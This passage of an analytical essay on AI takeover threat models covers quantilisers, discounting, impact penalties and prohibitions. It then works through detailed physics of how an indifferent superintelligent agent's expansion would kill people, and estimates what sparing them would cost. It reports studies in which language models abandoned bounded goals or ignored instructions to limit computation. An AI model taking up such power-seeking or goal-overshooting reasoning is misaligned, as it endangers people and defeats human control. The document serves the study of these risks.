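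*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where the trusted distribution would come from. Human plans include few examples of running industry on a superhuman scale. To get unusually good results, the designers would have to make $q$ very small, and at one in a million the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster in each of 10,000 independent decisions amounts to a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

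*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends its results about shuffled goals to quantilisers, so an agent needn't choose the very best plan for those results to apply. However, the $P(x)/q$ limit holds for every goal, so the protection depends on how good the distribution is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a more practical objection. Making an agent optimise less restricts its planning everywhere, including where there is no danger, and the paper expects this to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure.

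### Discounting the future

An agent that discounts the future gives each year $\gamma$ times the weight of the year before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. Suppose the agent can either make 100 paperclips a year in its existing factory, or spend three years seizing power, making nothing, and then make 500 a year. The factory is worth $100/(1-\gamma)$ and seizing power is worth $500\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent prefers to seize power only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.58. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the factory is worth 200 and seizing power is worth 125. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the factory is worth 1,000 and seizing power is worth 3,645.

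*Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, also notes that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure or intelligence less valuable. The argument for human extinction in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* also concerns an agent that plans over the long term. But if an agent could gain a lot by seizing power, it would refrain only if it were very impatient. If seizing power would let it make a million paperclips a year, it would keep its factory only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.05.

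Discounting also needn't stop an expansion that has already started. Bostrom considers an agent deciding whether to launch another space probe 100 million years from now. Today, the agent places almost no value on the resources the probe would gather or on those needed to launch it. Discounting shrinks both values by the same factor, so the launch can still be worthwhile.

Once it has power, an impatient agent is much worse for people than a patient one. Suppose the agent could start converting Earth immediately or spend a year moving everyone to safety first. The delay would lose it a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the total value, where $\gamma$ is its yearly discount factor. That is half the value if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but only a millionth if $\gamma$ is 0.999999. An impatient agent also gains little from distant galaxies, because it can't reach them soon enough, so Earth makes up a larger share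 of what it wants. Heavy discounting does give an agent less reason to seize power, but it protects people only if it keeps the agent from doing so.

Developers could try to produce short-sighted agents through myopic training, which makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a set time horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who combined myopic training with feedback based on an overseer's approval. They found that the combination could prevent language-model agents from exploiting flaws in their rewards over several steps, including in a software development task. This is evidence that developers can avoid rewarding long schemes, but it doesn't establish that the trained system places no value on the distant future.

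### Penalties and prohibitions

*Superintelligence* allows an exception to the counting argument for goals that penalise excessively wide-ranging effects on the world. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner and colleagues developed, is one such penalty. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other, auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula:

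$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\right|}{\mathrm{SCALE}(s)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. $Q_i(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ after that action, and $a_0$ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing. SCALE can be the sum of $Q_i(s,a_0)$ over the auxiliary goals. The designers choose $\lambda$, and a larger value makes the agent more cautious.

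Suppose an agent must decide, now or never, whether to strip a valley for a reward of 5. The auxiliary goals are making steel and growing wheat, and the agent could attain 10 of each if it did nothing. Stripping the valley raises steel to 60 and cuts wheat to 0. These changes add up to 60, and dividing by the scale of 20 gives a penalty of $3\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent strips the valley for a net reward of 2. With $\lambda = 2$, the net reward would be $-1$, so it leaves the valley alone. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and most of this penalty comes from the extra steel.

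This makes the method better at discouraging an agent from gaining power than at restraining one that already has it. If the agent could strip the valley whenever it liked, it could attain about 60 steel even after doing nothing today. The only change would then be the lost wheat, and the penalty would fall to 10/70 of $\lambda$, or about $0.14\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, that is too little to stop an agent that gets a reward of 5 for stripping the valley, but more than enough to stop the paperclip counter, which gains less than a millionth of a point. A limited goal and a modest penalty therefore work much better together than either does alone, provided the auxiliary goals reflect the damage to what people need.

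*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method that adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent operates, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is useful for mistakes that people can recover from, but it offers little protection against human extinction, because a low long-run rate still permits the single occurrence that would kill everyone.

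A fixed prohibition rules out a plan however well it scores, so an agent told "do not take what people live on" couldn't take farmland even to make more paperclips. The usual objection is that the agent would find a way round the wording. IEET recounts an example from Bostrom in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into a grin. When its programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Similarly, an agent forbidden to take farmland might ruin it with waste heat from factories elsewhere.

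A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed a much broader instruction: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or stopping the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that if an AI can't understand that, there's no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips" either. This is a good reply to the idea that a very capable agent would misunderstand plain instructions, but it leaves open whether developers can get the agent to care about the prohibition as they meant it.

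A rule against any chance of killing somebody would forbid every plan, because even running an ordinary factory carries some chance of doing so. The designers must therefore allow some small risk, and people's safety then depends on where the designers set the limit and how well the agent estimates the risk.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems based on optimisation treat rules that should be absolute as weights they can trade off, a failure it calls "boundary trading". On this view, a large enough gain would always override the prohibition. The claim seems too strong to cover every possible design, because a program could discard forbidden plans before the agent compares scores, leaving the agent nothing to trade. But the program would need a reliable way to recognise forbidden plans. The worry applies better to systems that learn restraint in training, because training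 may produce only a strong reluctance.

### Tests on language models

All these proposals assume that an agent will follow the limits in its goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do so in four simple text environments. The four tasks were harvesting a resource that regrows, keeping one quantity near a target, keeping two quantities near their targets, and balancing two goals with diminishing returns. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps and saw its full history and a separate reward for each objective. The behaviour the designers wanted also scored highest, so a model couldn't gain by exploiting a loophole.

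Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities under control for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one until that quantity was more than 200 units too high. In another, its additions grew by about five units at a time, and by step 99 it was adding 325 to a quantity already more than 10,000 units over its target. The benchmark gave that step a reward of 325 and a penalty of nearly 110,000.

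The goals with diminishing returns produced similar failures. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its effort between two goals, but from step 11 it put all of it into one and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Explicitly telling the models to balance the goals reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In the harvesting environment, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and fell into repetitive cycles.

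The paperclip counter pursues its limited goal too strictly, whereas these models scored very badly on theirs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that a model starts copying its own recent actions or falls back on maximising by default, but they don't claim to know the mechanism. They identified the failures by reading logs and report no overall failure rates. Both models are well behind current ones. The study is good evidence that a system can understand a bounded goal and still stop following it, but weak evidence about how often today's systems would.

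*SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which language models tune physics simulations, found behaviour closer to Bostrom's example. Experts who read the logs found that some models reached an acceptable solution early but kept looking for the best one, despite explicit instructions that every attempt added to the total computation. Some also chose far finer resolutions than the task required. But other models stopped too early and missed more efficient solutions, which suggests poor judgement about when to stop more than a consistent drive to keep going.

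## How large-scale conversion of matter would kill people

An agent with no such limit could kill everyone without attacking anybody. People need food, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and industrial expansion (the rapid growth of machines, mining and energy use) would eventually take all of these away. Some people might already have died while the agent was seizing power. What kills the rest depends mainly on how much energy the agent uses. Humanity now uses about $2\times10^{13}$ watts, and counting how many times that figure doubles is a simple way to follow the expansion.

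### Land, water and fuel

Suppose the agent runs on solar panels that deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, about a fifth of the sunlight at a reasonably sunny site. After five doublings of energy use, the panels would cover about 16 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the world's cropland. After eight, they would cover almost all ice-free land. An indifferent agent picks sites for its own convenience, and farmland is flat and already has roads, though the agent might fill the deserts first or float panels on the sea.

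Machines also need cooling. If the agent shed all its heat by evaporating fresh water, after five doublings it would evaporate about 8,000 cubic kilometres a year, around twice what people now take from rivers, lakes and wells for all purposes. It could use seawater instead, but would do so only if that served its ends. Fertiliser made with natural gas helps to feed about half the world's population, so an agent that took the gas could cause a famine even if it left farmland alone.

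Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, emphasises two other routes, in which the agent burns the biosphere for fuel or encloses the Sun and lets the Earth freeze. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate, and that this is much more important than enclosing the Sun and easier to believe. The climate damage would probably come first, because an economy 32 times the size of today's could starve most people while using only about one part in 200 billion of the power that a full set of collectors around the Sun could supply.

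### How fast machines could multiply

Human labour limits how fast industry grows today, because new factories need workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated US economy could copy itself if robots did this work, using government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods, its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

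Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in another two. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, though an indifferent agent would have no climate reason to avoid them.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months without assuming any new technology. An automated economy needs no offices, and it could run every plant about as well as the best ones. It could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and go back to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. He is most confident about the savings on offices and other things that only human workers need, while the other changes depend on less certain estimates.

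Construction time sets a stubborn limit. If each unit of capital can produce $k$ units of new capital a year, but these take $L$ years to install, the growth rate $r$ satisfies

$$r = k\,e^{-rL}.$$

With $k=1$ and a six-month lag, the economy doubles about every 12 months. Making its machines ten times as productive only cuts this to about three months, because concrete still has to set and chip factories still take time to reach good yields. A commenter on Binder's post proposed shrinking the machinery instead, since many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The commenter conceded that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule. The small economy would also have to build full-sized equipment eventually.

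Some living things copy themselves faster than any of these estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, and suggests that if robots could replicate as fast as fruit flies breed, industry could expand at that rate. This is good evidence that physics allows very fast replication, but weaker evidence that factories could achieve it, because they would also have to make complex parts such as microchips.

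In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's output of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. But they assume that human managers and workers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the first few years better than later ones.

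Forecasters disagree widely about the later years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* contrasts economists such as Acemoglu (2024), who expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best, with writers such as Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who expect something far more radical. Binder replies that the economists mostly assume AI never becomes able to do human work. A reader of Part 1 objected more specifically that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would take more than the entire economy. Binder expects rising mining costs to slow growth only a little, since mining makes up about 1% of output, but his tables provide little evidence about an economy thousands of times larger than the one they describe.

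### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so an agent that relied on them would run out of land before it overheated the planet. Nuclear fission, fusion, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space all add extra heat.

The Earth absorbs about $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times what people use. Since 6,000 lies between $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$, energy use would match the Sun after 12 to 13 doublings. A warm body radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the surface has to warm until it radiates the extra heat away. Starting from today's average of about 288 kelvin (15°C), the new temperature is approximately

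$$T = 288\left(1+\frac{P}{1.2\times10^{17}}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $P$ is the added heat in watts.

| Doublings of energy use | Added heat (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | $1.3\times10^{15}$ | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 8 | $5.1\times10^{15}$ | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | $2.0\times10^{16}$ | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | $8.2\times10^{16}$ | 68% | 40°C |
| 13 | $1.6\times10^{17}$ | 137% | 69°C |

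When the added heat equals the absorbed sunlight, the average surface temperature is about 70°C. The formula probably understates the warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. It also leaves out carbon dioxide from burning fuel. The oceans would slow the warming at first. At 12 doublings, the added heat would take about three weeks to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by one degree, and more than two years to warm the whole ocean that much.

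The first six doublings of energy use cause less warming than people have already caused with greenhouse gases, and the next six make most of the planet uninhabitable. On Binder's figures, if energy use doubled yearly after a slow start, it would match the energy Earth receives from the Sun after about 16 years. With the same slow start, it would take about 10 years if energy use doubled every four months and about 27 if it doubled every two years. All three estimates extend his method well past the point where he expects new technology to make it obsolete.

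Heat gives the agent its own reason to move industry into space, where it can keep adding radiators, but the move might not happen in time to help anyone. Many machines work at temperatures that would kill wheat, so heat would endanger people's food supply long before it damaged the agent's equipment.

### The biosphere as fuel

Plants and animals store energy and carbon in a form that machines could use. The best-known version of this danger is "gray goo", a swarm of microscopic robots that eat living matter to copy themselves. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculates how quickly such robots could consume the biosphere, whose mass he puts at about $5\times10^{15}$ kilograms.

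Robert Freitas estimates that a very simple replicator would need around 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. With unlimited food and no other obstacles, one replicator's descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to spread round the world, but an agent could cut that to about 40 minutes by releasing them at a million sites.

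Chemistry and heat slow this down much more. The designs Freitas considers need more sulphur than living matter supplies, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. Building a kilogram of replicators would also release about 100 megajoules of heat. If the swarm held global warming to about 4°C, it would need about 20 months to finish. The last few doublings, when the swarm is large enough to heat the planet, would take nearly all of that time.

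The process could take less than twenty months. Freitas chose 4°C to test whether defenders would notice the swarm in time, but an agent that had already won would not need to hide. If it let the surface reach the boiling point of water, his figures give about 12 days for the final doubling. He also discusses a theoretical chemistry that would release a thousandth as much waste heat and cut this to about 1,000 seconds, but says nobody has a design for it.

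Some writers have more basic doubts about whether such replicators could work at all. Freitas himself thinks a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take long, deliberate effort to develop. He also considers airborne replicators that could build themselves from gases in the air and blot out the Sun. These would have to be made from only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Hal Finney, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), doubts is possible. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that real replicators wouldn't multiply indefinitely, because they would wear out or their operator would turn them to other work.

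The agent could use the biosphere without microscopic robots, for example by cutting down forests and burning them in power stations. Freitas's figures imply that burning everything alive would release about $10^{23}$ joules, equal to 160 years of present human energy use. Once energy use had doubled ten times from that level, the agent would use the same amount in two months. Living matter is therefore a valuable fuel early in the expansion but a minor one later, when the land underneath may be worth more. Human bodies make up less than a ten-thousandth of living matter, so being made of useful atoms, a reason Yudkowsky gives, would be one of the least important reasons people would die.

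Burning the biosphere would leave people nothing to eat. It would also roughly double the carbon dioxide in the air, if most of the carbon stayed there. It would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen, too little to suffocate anyone.

Ordinary rock, unlike living matter, provides too little energy to fuel replicators. Freitas calculates that the radioactive elements in a cubic metre of crust release less than a millionth of a watt, while his replicators need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machine. An agent turning the planet's rock into machinery therefore has to get most of the energy elsewhere, and the Sun is by far the largest source nearby.

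### Blocking the Sun

A Dyson swarm is a large number of collectors around the Sun that capture most of its light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build one by taking Mercury apart. Mercury is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half its mass would make enough reflectors to cover a sphere the size of its orbit, at about 4 kilograms per square metre.

Armstrong and Sandberg's project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and assumes that the collectors turn a third of the light they catch into usable energy. A tenth of this energy launches material into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put in orbit, and then beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. On these assumptions, the first square kilometre would launch about 33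 kilograms of rock a second, enough in five years to make another 670 square kilometres of collectors. By their calculation, Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises this part of the paper because its timetable would produce too much heat. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes $1.8\times10^{30}$ joules. If the agent did most of that in four years, and nine times as much energy turned into heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. The launched material could carry off some heat, and the agent could do much of the processing in space, but no ordinary mining equipment would survive anything close to that temperature.

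But the agent could manage with much less material. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely collector is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. Surrounding the Sun with this film would take only about 0.1% of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts. If the agent kept Mercury below 1,000 kelvin, it could launch this much in roughly 20 years with half its energy wasted, or 200 years with 90% wasted. So 31 years seems too fast for dismantling Mercury, but about right for blocking out the Sun if the agent's launch system is efficient.

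The Earth would be outside such a swarm and would go dark unless the agent left a gap for sunlight. Because the swarm grows exponentially, most of the dimming would come in the last few years of construction. Photosynthesis would stop, and anyone still relying on crops would starve once stored food ran out.

Soares says the Earth would also freeze, which is less certain. The swarm eventually has to get rid of the energy it captures. If it radiated this energy equally in all directions as infrared, the Earth would receive about as much heat as it does from the Sun today, so it would be dark but not necessarily frozen. The Earth would freeze if the agent beamed the energy away, used it to launch probes, or pointed its radiators away from the Earth.

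In that case, the land would cool first. Air stores so little heat that it would lose about a degree every 12 hours if nothing replaced the heat the Earth radiates. The interiors of the continents would freeze within a week or two. The top 100 metres of the ocean hold about 30 times as much heat as the air, so the open sea would take roughly a year to start freezing over. The ice would be several metres thick after another year and about 100 metres thick after a century. Because the ice would insulate the water below, the deepest water would stay liquid for tens of thousands of years.

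### Dismantling the planet

Pulling a planet apart against its own gravity takes about $3GM^2/5R$ of energy, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the planet's mass and $R$ its radius. For the Earth this is about $2.2\times10^{32}$ joules, some 120 times as much as for Mercury. The sunlight the Earth absorbs would take about 60 million years to supply that much energy, while the Sun's whole output, $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts, would take about a week. An agent therefore probably couldn't dismantle the Earth until it had built a large part of a Dyson swarm.

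Even with a complete swarm, taking the Earth apart would take longer than a week. At the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, collecting the energy would take about seven months. Heat would slow the work much more. If the agent lost as much energy to heat as it put into the work, and kept the surface below 1,000 kelvin, it would need about 240,000 years. To go faster, it would have to find some other way of getting heat off the planet. Everyone would still die at the beginning of the project, because no one could survive a surface anywhere near that temperature.

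### Survival in hiding

Bunkers and remote settlements protect people from disasters that end. After a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption, survivors could live on stored food until the sky cleared and they could farm again. If an agent kept converting the world's matter, conditions outside would keep getting worse, and any stockpile would eventually run out.

A remote island or an Antarctic station would fail early because it shares its air, sea and sunlight with everyone else. A deep bunker would last longer, since heat from the surface takes around 300 years to soak through 100 metres of rock. The harder problem is growing food without the Sun. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and crops under lamps might turn 1% of the electricity into something edible, so each person would need around 10 kilowatts. The Earth's internal heat reaches the surface at only about 0.05 watts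 per square metre on average. If a bunker could turn a tenth of this into electricity, it would have to collect heat from two square kilometres for each inhabitant, though a much smaller area would be enough in volcanic regions.

A large nuclear reactor could feed about 100,000 people in this way, for as long as they had fuel and could replace their pumps, lamps and control systems. Today those parts come from a worldwide industry that the agent would have taken over or destroyed. A well-prepared settlement might last for decades, far longer than most people would survive on the surface. Its heat would make it easy to find, but even if the agent never looked, mining the crust would eventually reach the bunker.

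## What it would cost an agent to leave people alive

An agent that can dismantle planets could also keep everyone fed, and some writers think this would use very little of its resources. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity, so even a tiny preference about people could determine what it does. Checking his guess requires working out what the agent would give up by sparing people, which is mostly sunlight and time. An agent with rivals might have to give up far more.

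### Sunlight

At the Earth's distance from the Sun, $d$ (about 150 million kilometres), sunlight has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$. The Earth's radius, $R$, is about 6,400 kilometres, so it blocks a disc of area $\pi R^2$. Its share of the light is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, where he compares asking an agent for this light to asking a billionaire for 77 dollars.

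A Dyson swarm would have to let this light through all year, while the Earth travels right round the Sun. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on what AI could mean for animal suffering, describes two ways to do it. Collectors with sensors and thrusters could move aside whenever they were about to shade the Earth, and the swarm would then lose only the $4.5\times10^{-10}$. Alternatively, the swarm could have a permanent gap along the whole band of the Earth's orbit. At the Earth's distance, this band is $2\pi d$ long and $2R$ wide, so its share of the light is

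$$\frac{2\pi d\times 2R}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{R}{d}\approx 4.3\times10^{-5}.$$

That is about one part in 23,000, or some 94,000 times as much light, but the collectors wouldn't need thrusters to dodge.

The permanent gap wouldn't work for simple orbiting mirrors, although the essay suggests it for them. Anything in free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on every lap, so the mirrors would keep passing through the gap. A permanent gap suits collectors that hover, such as reflecting sheets of about 1.5 grams per square metre, which the pressure of sunlight could hold up against the Sun's gravity. Orbiting collectors would have to move aside or turn edge-on to the Sun as they passed in front of the Earth.

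Both figures also treat the Sun as a point, when it is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, the narrow band would show the Earth only a thin strip of the Sun and let through less than 1% of its normal light. A single layer of collectors would need much larger openings to leave the whole Sun visible:

| Type of swarm | Light lost if the Sun were a point | Light lost with the whole Sun visible, from one layer at Mercury's distance |
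| --- | --- | --- |
| Collectors that move aside | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Permanent gap | $4.3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.7% |

Nearly all of the extra light would miss the Earth, so a second layer farther out could catch most of it. The loss would then fall back towards the smaller figures, but the agent would have to build more collectors. It would also have to maintain either kind of opening. *Welfare biology and AI* points out that collectors fail and drift, so a swarm that spared the Earth at first could gradually darken it without upkeep.

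The agent could also close the swarm completely and grow people's food under lamps. Yudkowsky notes that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts. Growing crops under lamps for a person in a bunker would take 10 kilowatts. Doing this for everyone would take around 100 times as much power as their bodies use, or about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output.

### Delay

These are all shares of one star's light, and an agent that spread through space would soon have many more stars. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the region we could still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, with $10^{21}$ to $10^{23}$ stars. For an agent that could reach most of them, the Earth's sunlight would be an extremely small loss. Delay would be a larger one, because the region is shrinking.

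The accelerating expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The reachable region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today, and this shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year on average. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts only 4 billion reachable galaxies in all, but the size of the total makes little difference to the share that a delay would lose:

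| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ | 20 million to 2 billion |
| 1 day | $5.5\times10^{-13}$ | 500 million to 50 billion |
| 1 month | $1.7\times10^{-11}$ | 17 billion to 1.7 trillion |
| 1 year | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 200 billion to 20 trillion |
| 5 years | $1\times10^{-9}$ | 1 trillion to 100 trillion |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth therefore corresponds to a delay of about two days to five years. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the agent by more like a month than a year. A month's delay would lose it about 17 trillionths of the reachable universe.

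For an agent that is still growing, losing sunlight amounts to a delay. If its power doubles every year and it gives up a small fraction $f$ of that power, it falls behind by about $f/\ln 2$ years. Giving up $4.5\times10^{-10}$ would delay it by about a fiftieth of a second, and giving up $4.3\times10^{-5}$ by about half an hour. Even the most wasteful design, which loses 0.7% of the Sun's light, would delay it by only about four days, so a pause in industrial growth is likely to matter more than the lost sunlight.

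The figures for delay assume that the agent can travel at close to the speed of light. An agent with a top speed of a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. But Ord finds that the proportion lost to a delay is much the same for any speed above about 2% of light speed. His figures also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If it stopped accelerating, waiting would matter even less.

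While the agent waits, the stars also burn their fuel. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so each year of waiting wastes another one part in 5 billion of its remaining light. An agent that ran on light from stars like the Sun might lose about twice what the table shows. It would lose less if it could get energy from matter in other ways. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

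Ord concludes that there isn't much reason to hurry. If another year of preparation made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or made success more likely by the same amount, waiting would be worthwhile. An agent might then hold back for reasons that have nothing to do with people, and keeping them alive in the meantime would take very little extra. But this helps people only while the agent is waiting. All these estimates assume a patient agent. One that values each year a millionth less than the year before would treat a year's delay as about 5,000 times as bad as Ord's figure implies.

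### A preserved Earth, shelters and uploads

Greenblatt gives similar estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects preserving the Earth to take more resources than keeping people in shelters, and shelters to take more than uploads. He estimates that preserving the Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the agent's resources, and uploads perhaps a trillionth or less. These are guesses, but the order is supported by rough arithmetic that assumes 8 billion people and an industry that doubles every year.

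Uploads need the fewest resources, partly because the agent could scan everyone, leave the software switched off for a few years and start it once energy was plentiful. Scanning 8 billion brains might then be the most demanding step. The agent might instead run all the uploads immediately, when its energy use had doubled six times from humanity's present level. If each upload used 100 watts, about as much as a living body, this would delay the agent by about eight hours and lose it a fifth of a trillionth of the reachable universe. Nobody knows how much power an upload would use.

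Keeping people supplied with food and air in shelters, at 10 kilowatts each, would take about $8\times10^{13}$ watts, or 6% of the agent's supply once energy use had doubled six times. Diverting that much would put the agent about 34 days behind, which is close to Christiano's figure of a month. If it waited until energy use had doubled ten times, the same shelters would delay it by only two days. But by then its waste heat could have warmed the Earth by about 12°C, and many of the people it meant to shelter might be dead. An agent that wants to save everyone therefore has to start early, when the shelters would take a larger share of its energy. Building them would add to the delay.

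To leave the Earth habitable, the agent would have to stop expanding here and continue elsewhere. If it began again in space with a sixteenth of the capacity it had built up on Earth, it would take four years to recover, and in that time it would lose slightly less than a billionth of the reachable universe. Supplies from its existing factories on Earth could shorten the delay. The agent would also permanently give up the Earth's matter, which is negligible beside that of $10^{21}$ stars.

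All these delays shrink in proportion if industry grows faster. With monthly doublings, the four years become four months and the 34 days become three. Christiano says that on MIRI's view of how AI will develop, which he finds implausible, keeping the Earth livable would delay the agent by hours or days. On that view, sparing people would take even fewer resources.

### What a small price means to an indifferent agent

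The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares implies that an agent that gives people no weight would still not give up resources to keep them alive. Yudkowsky applies the point to sunlight, arguing that if the agent leaves a hole in its swarm so that light reaches the Earth, it does "a little worse" at everything else it wants and gets nothing it values in return.

The Sun could supply the agent with far more energy than the biosphere could, but that doesn't protect the biosphere either. As Soares writes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, the agent "can just harvest both". He adds that energy from living matter could speed up the agent's thinking, technology or probes, and so let it reach galaxies it would otherwise miss.

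Christiano calls that gain a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping the Earth livable. Whether he is right depends on when the agent burns the biosphere. Living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning it all would release about $2\times10^{22}$ joules, a fifth of what Freitas's larger estimate of the biosphere implies. Once energy use had doubled ten times, the agent would use that much in about 12 days, so the fuel could save it at most 12 days, which is less than Christiano's month of delay. After only six doublings, the same fuel would last about six months. But the real saving would probably be much smaller, because extra fuel does little for an agent that is short of machines to use it. Once the agent had captured the Sun's whole output, the biosphere would supply its energy for less than a millisecond.

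Even then, the agent would gain something as long as the fuel yielded more energy than it took to collect. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument tend to accept this point. One commenter on the forum version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, said it was obvious that superintelligences with no concern for people wouldn't spare the sunlight, and asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's argument that they might care a little. How much an agent would give up by sparing people matters only if it has some reason to spare them.

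### When agents compete

So far we have assumed that the agent has no rivals, so anything it didn't take today would still be there next month, apart from a few galaxies that would have moved out of reach. But if two agents are racing for the same resources, each can take whatever the other leaves.

Suppose two rivals start with equal capacity, which doubles every week, and one of them pauses for four weeks to protect people. The other grows to 16 times its original capacity, leaving the agent that paused with one-seventeenth of their combined capacity instead of half. If both then grow at the same rate, the one that paused never catches up. A lone agent that paused for four weeks would lose only about 15 trillionths of the reachable universe.

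Weekly doubling is much faster than Binder's estimates for factories, and the result depends heavily on it. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a commenter considers a colony in space that doubles every month. Starting from a billion kilograms of equipment, it could take Mercury apart in about four years, ignoring the problem of heat. At about that speed, a four-week pause would leave the more considerate agent with a third of the total:

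| Doubling time | Rival's relative size after a four-week pause | Share left to the agent that paused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 16 times | 6% |
| 4 weeks | 2 times | 33% |
| 4 months | 1.17 times | 46% |
| 1 year | 1.05 times | 49% |

Even with yearly doublings, the agent loses more than 1% of everything the two could divide between them. That is far more than a billionth, so a concern for people strong enough to make a lone agent spare them might be far too weak in a race.

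A rule that permanently slows an agent's growth can set it back more than a pause would. The Sun's output is about 44 doublings above humanity's present energy use. If protecting farmland and fresh water made one agent grow 5% more slowly than its rival, that agent would be more than two doublings behind when the rival reached the Sun's output, and would have less than a fifth of their combined capacity.

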